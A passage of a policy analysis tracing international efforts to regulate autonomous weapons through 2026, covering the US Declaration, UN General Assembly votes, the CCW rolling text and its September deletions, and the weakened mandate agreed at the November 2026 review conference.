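That same month, the six states turned their proposal into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which gave commanders more specific instructions. Before an attack, a commander should consider who is likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, how well it identifies targets, and what danger its strike poses to civilians. Soldiers may rely on the weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence, which depends partly on the alternatives and the urgency. Commanders may even need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution,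 if it would endanger fewer civilians than another weapon.

The draft articles resemble a treaty, with numbered articles and frequent use of "must". Under Article 7, however, they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". Poland joined the sponsors in May 2023, but the Group of Governmental Experts adopted neither this text nor any of the competing proposals. It agreed only on some non-binding conclusions about existing law. The sponsors tried again in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Estonia among the new sponsors.

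The draft articles support the American reply on one point, that Washington had not retreated from its position in Geneva. They do not meet the advocates' main demand for new law.

### The American argument against negotiating

Breaking Defense had also asked the State Department about the call from Costa Rica for a treaty. The department answered that it was "not the right time" to negotiate one. It said a negotiation was "likely to fail" because governments in Geneva still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. They should first clarify what humanitarian law requires of autonomous weapons, it said. It argued that the joint proposal would do that, and that governments that wanted a treaty should support the proposal as "an intermediate step".

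States did disagree, and in 2024 Russia and Türkiye were still insisting on an agreed definition before they would discuss regulation. But Guterres and Spoljaric saw disagreement as a reason for a treaty. They argued that without a specific agreement, "States can hold different views about how these general rules apply", and that a treaty would settle the matter. Negotiators often work out definitions during negotiations. The American prediction of failure was also partly self-fulfilling, because under the CCW's consensus rule an American objection was enough to make a negotiation fail.

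The diplomats whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed for *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) disagreed about whether to accept an intermediate step. Some thought that any agreed text would influence governments and give later negotiators something to build on. Others feared that reluctant states would cite a weak text as proof that they had done their part. The State Department's answers did little to address this concern, since they contained no promise to negotiate afterwards. Australia, one of the joint proposal's sponsors, still opposed treaty negotiations in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024).

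### A treaty without the major military powers

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated outside the CCW. Some of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees doubted that a text on autonomous weapons would achieve much without the states that use such weapons or are likely to.

The mine convention seems to have influenced at least one government that did not join it, the United States. American forces used almost no anti-personnel mines between 1991 and 2024, although no treaty prohibited their use. But this restraint weakened when a major war began in Europe. Russia used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

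Some parties then began to leave the conventions. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect in March 2025. That year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also announced that they would withdraw from the mine convention, citing security. Ukraine announced a suspension because the convention does not let a country at war withdraw until the war is over. All six countries border Russia, which has joined neither convention. Blanchard and Goussac found that some states reasoned similarly about autonomous weapons and were unwilling to accept limits that their adversaries did not.

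A treaty without the major powers could therefore still shape what its members buy and export, and might make the weapons less acceptable in other countries. It would be weakest where a member faced a well-armed non-member across a border.

The ICRC (2026) prefers two older precedents, the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, because both were preventive. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the laser ban. But blinding lasers were probably easier to give up than drones that can keep attacking when the enemy jams their radio links. Some of the diplomats interviewed in 2025 expected no progress until autonomous weapons caused a disaster, as Israel's cluster munitions had in Lebanon in 2006, two years before the Convention on Cluster Munitions was adopted.

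Compliance would be harder to verify than it is for mines. A party to the mine convention has to destroy its stockpile, and outsiders can watch. An armed drone might require an operator to confirm each target in one mode and attack without confirmation in another. An inspector who examined the drone could not tell which mode the army planned to use, and few armies would show a foreign inspector their targeting code. Even if the drone had only the first mode, a software update could add the second overnight.

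The difficulty of verification is a serious weakness in any treaty that regulates how much autonomy a weapon has. The Declaration has no verification either, so this is not a reason to prefer it. Treaties can also matter without inspections, and the ban on blinding laser weapons has none. Investigators could sometimes establish from wreckage, logs or witnesses what a weapon had attacked, and a ban on targeting people would give them a clearer rule to apply than a duty to take "appropriate" care.

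### The General Assembly votes and Austria's two roles

While the Geneva talks were stalled, Austria took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2023 it introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 43 co-sponsors. The resolution asked Guterres to collect governments' views and report on them, and put the subject on the following year's agenda. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023). The United States voted in favour. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against, and China and Israel abstained.

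On 2 December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a second Austrian resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It arranged two days of consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, not only parties to the CCW. The United States again voted yes. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no, and India switched from voting no to abstaining. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained after voting for the first resolution. In 2025, all of these six except Romania moved to withdraw from the mine convention or suspend their participation in it.

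These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. Neither resolution called for negotiations, so the United States could vote for both without changing its position. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few "highly-militarised states" had insisted on weakening the second text.

Austria was working on the US Declaration at the same time. In March 2024 it took charge of the Declaration's working group on oversight, and at the end of April it hosted a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, which drew more than 1,000 people from 144 countries. Ireland, Malawi and the Dominican Republic also endorsed the Declaration and co-sponsored the 2024 resolution. This overlap is good evidence against the fear that the Declaration would draw governments away from a treaty, at least for those already committed to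 one. It is weaker evidence about undecided governments, because nobody had yet asked them to vote on opening negotiations.

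## Both efforts under the Trump administration, 2025–2026

Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, date the end of the Declaration's diplomatic process to 2025, the year the administration that created it left office and Donald Trump returned. The working groups had been due to report to a second plenary that year.

The Declaration has no withdrawal procedure, so the United States could abandon the meetings without renouncing the text. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still counts itself among the endorsers. The other governments' promises did not depend on the American one, so Canada or Portugal could go on applying the ten measures to its own forces. But the Declaration had no secretariat, and the United States had done most of the organising.

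### American votes and the A Coruña summit

In October 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, having supported the first such resolution a year earlier. The vote was in line with a wider objection that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had raised the month before, when he told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Biden administration had also opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it had sought non-binding talks on military AI, which the Trump administration was now rejecting too.

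The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, had a similar result. Of the 85 states represented, 35 endorsed the outcome, but the United States and China did not. About 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed the outcome of the Seoul summit in 2024. The A Coruña text was also non-binding. It called for human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training, most of which the United States had asked other countries to accept in 2023. Its content was therefore probably not the main reason the United States did not endorse it.

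### Speed and Directive 3000.09

Jenkins had used the phrase "responsible speed" in 2023, but the Pentagon's own policy now put more weight on speed. In January 2026 the Defense Department, which had begun calling itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy directing the armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy treated slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned systems, and it directed officials to write contracts allowing the military to put AI to any lawful use.

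In June Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The department had published no new version by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who had argued for confidence-building measures before the Declaration existed, sees the memorandum's accountability rules as a continuation of existing policy. American policy already held the people who authorise and operate a weapon responsible for using it with care and within the law. But a revised directive could keep that rule and still shorten or drop the two senior reviews, the part of the directive most likely to delay a weapon.

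Meanwhile, American forces were relying heavily on software of a kind that the Declaration covered but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not. They used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report relayed by InternetUA. The Declaration's meetings would have been an obvious place for other governments to ask how officers had checked so many targets in a day.

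### The draft text in Geneva

The treaty talks had been going better than in 2022. In 2023 the CCW's parties told the Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, did this through a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2026) would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons to attack civilians. States would also refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. They could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. The ban on attacking civilians restates existing law, as the prohibitions in the American-led proposal of 2022 largely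 did. The rules on manufacture and transfer would add to existing law because they would apply before anyone used the weapons.

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" drew the most attention. An earlier draft put "control" first and prohibited the use of weapons that operate without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In either order, the phrase combined "judgment", the American term, with "control", the term most other states preferred. "Context-appropriate" allowed states to keep disagreeing about what each situation required. Most governments would probably accept a crew that switches on a gun to defend a warship against missiles and then watches it. For a munition that hunts trucks on a public road, one government could insist that an operator confirm each strike, while another could say that the commander's decision to launch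 was enough.

In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was above 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots. The United States and Russia still held that existing law was enough. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a March 2026 report carried by ThePrint, that other states wanted new rules because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. In August the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken the draft's prohibitions or its description of an autonomous weapon.

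### The deletions of September 2026

From 31 August to 4 September, the group held its last session before the CCW's review conference. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States now wanted something closer to guidelines, and Russia, India and Türkiye supported that position. American diplomats had formally asked at least six governments for their backing, which one diplomat took as a sign that the United States did want a consensus.

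The most detailed account of the final day comes from The Washington Post, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relayed it in English, and InternetUA gave further details. The delegations met behind closed doors, without cameras or campaigners. For about 15 hours American and Russian diplomats made one change after another. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and the smaller ones could not keep up. By the end the text had lost:

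- the requirement that autonomous weapons work "predictably" and "reliably";
- the provision on taking ethical considerations into account;
- the requirement that a person review military targets identified by AI before a strike.

The last deletion was consistent with older American policy, since Directive 3000.09 has never required a person to approve each target. The first is harder to explain, because "reliable" is one of the Pentagon's own five principles for AI and the Declaration called for every endorser to test its systems rigorously. The reason may be that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, while a phrase in a set of "elements of an instrument" might one day become a treaty obligation.

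Even so, the group adopted the report by consensus, which it had failed to do with its recommendations in 2021. The Dutch government called this a significant breakthrough, and The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that diplomats and arms control experts considered it the most substantial progress in more than a decade of talks.

The report also describes lethal autonomous weapon systems, though not in a legally binding definition. Such a system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The Phalanx gun would probably qualify because it can shoot at crewed aircraft as well as missiles.

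In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the words "operating together" are too loose. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated", which covered only components that a weapon needs in order to work. It would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, and points to networks in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several weapons may attack it. The parts that make up "the weapon" can then change from one strike to the next. A surveillance sensor might need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it could feed data to one.

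### The October vote and the rival mandates

On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against and nine abstained (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States voted no, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. It had supported the General Assembly's 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which did not call for negotiations.

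The vote shows how few governments were willing to oppose negotiations in public. It is weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because "an instrument" can also be a set of guidelines. During the review conference three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a lower figure for treaty support. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since the General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties, but some governments evidently favored negotiations more than a binding treaty.

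Delegations to the conference had three mandates to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the most ambitious one, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Their paper relied on the elements that the expert group had agreed in September and listed no prohibitions or restrictions of its own, so it covered only what the United States and Russia had left in those elements.

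Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. The United States presented its own plan on the first day of the conference. The plan was for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

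### The Seventh Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

Russia had begun obstructing the CCW's work a few days earlier. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would accept the agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and if any party could have the slot stopped by alleging a breach. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that Russia's target was the European Union, an observer that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected to it.

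On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference itself in the same dispute, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The other delegations avoided the veto by talking informally, but Russia kept the EU and other observers out.

Schialer's proposal won the support of a clear majority early in the week, and a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline instead. The closest account of what happened next is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome it describes matches the news agencies' reports. The wording grew weaker in stages:

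- By Thursday evening delegations had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, the sign that a phrase is in dispute. They had "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law.
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.
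- During the night supporters of a treaty offered a plain "protocol". They then offered an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" and later without it.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified whether any part would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
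- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report back in 2028.

According to talk among delegates, the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. All but Israel had endorsed the Declaration. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Because Russia refused, these governments did not have to decide whether to block a treaty mandate themselves.

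A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted rules, including Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria, made concessions in the last hours because they were afraid of going home with nothing. The consensus rule also allowed them to veto the weak mandate, but the expert group might then have had no mandate at all, which would have suited Russia better than them.

### Half full or half empty

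Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. The ICRC, which had called before the conference for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, complained that states had put off the problem for another two years.

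The CCW's successive mandates lend some support to Nakamitsu's point. In 2021 the parties agreed to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate "an instrument". A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. The General Assembly used the word in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention against cybercrime. But that mandate specified a convention, while the new CCW mandate leaves the legal form open. Russia or the United States can therefore block the text while the group is writing it, and again in 2028 if the other states want to adopt it as a protocol.

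Some supporters of a treaty had already given up on the CCW. The weekend before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" like those that produced the conventions on mines and cluster munitions. As with those conventions, the result would probably be a stronger text that the governments that had resisted binding rules in Geneva would not join.

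The other route is through the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority is enough even on important questions. Human Rights Watch had discussed both options in 2022. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is a good precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that worked by consensus, and within a week its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly and won the vote easily. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have the votes to open negotiations there, if the 163 states that voted in October would do so again. They do not yet have a finished text, and no vote in the Assembly can oblige the United States or Russia to join a treaty.

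### The understanding between Trump and Xi

In November 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers military AI more generally, but it is unclear how much involvement Trump and Xi meant. Human involvement includes even an officer approving a list of recommended targets without reading it, or a commander launching a munition and learning an hour later what it hit.

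An understanding between two presidents creates no treaty obligation, and either can drop it as easily as the United States dropped the Declaration's meetings. But it includes China, which never endorsed the Declaration and whose ships and aircraft regularly meet American ones in the western Pacific. If officials from the two countries discuss what their autonomous vehicles will do in such encounters, those talks will come closer to the Cold War agreements on incidents at sea than the Declaration did.
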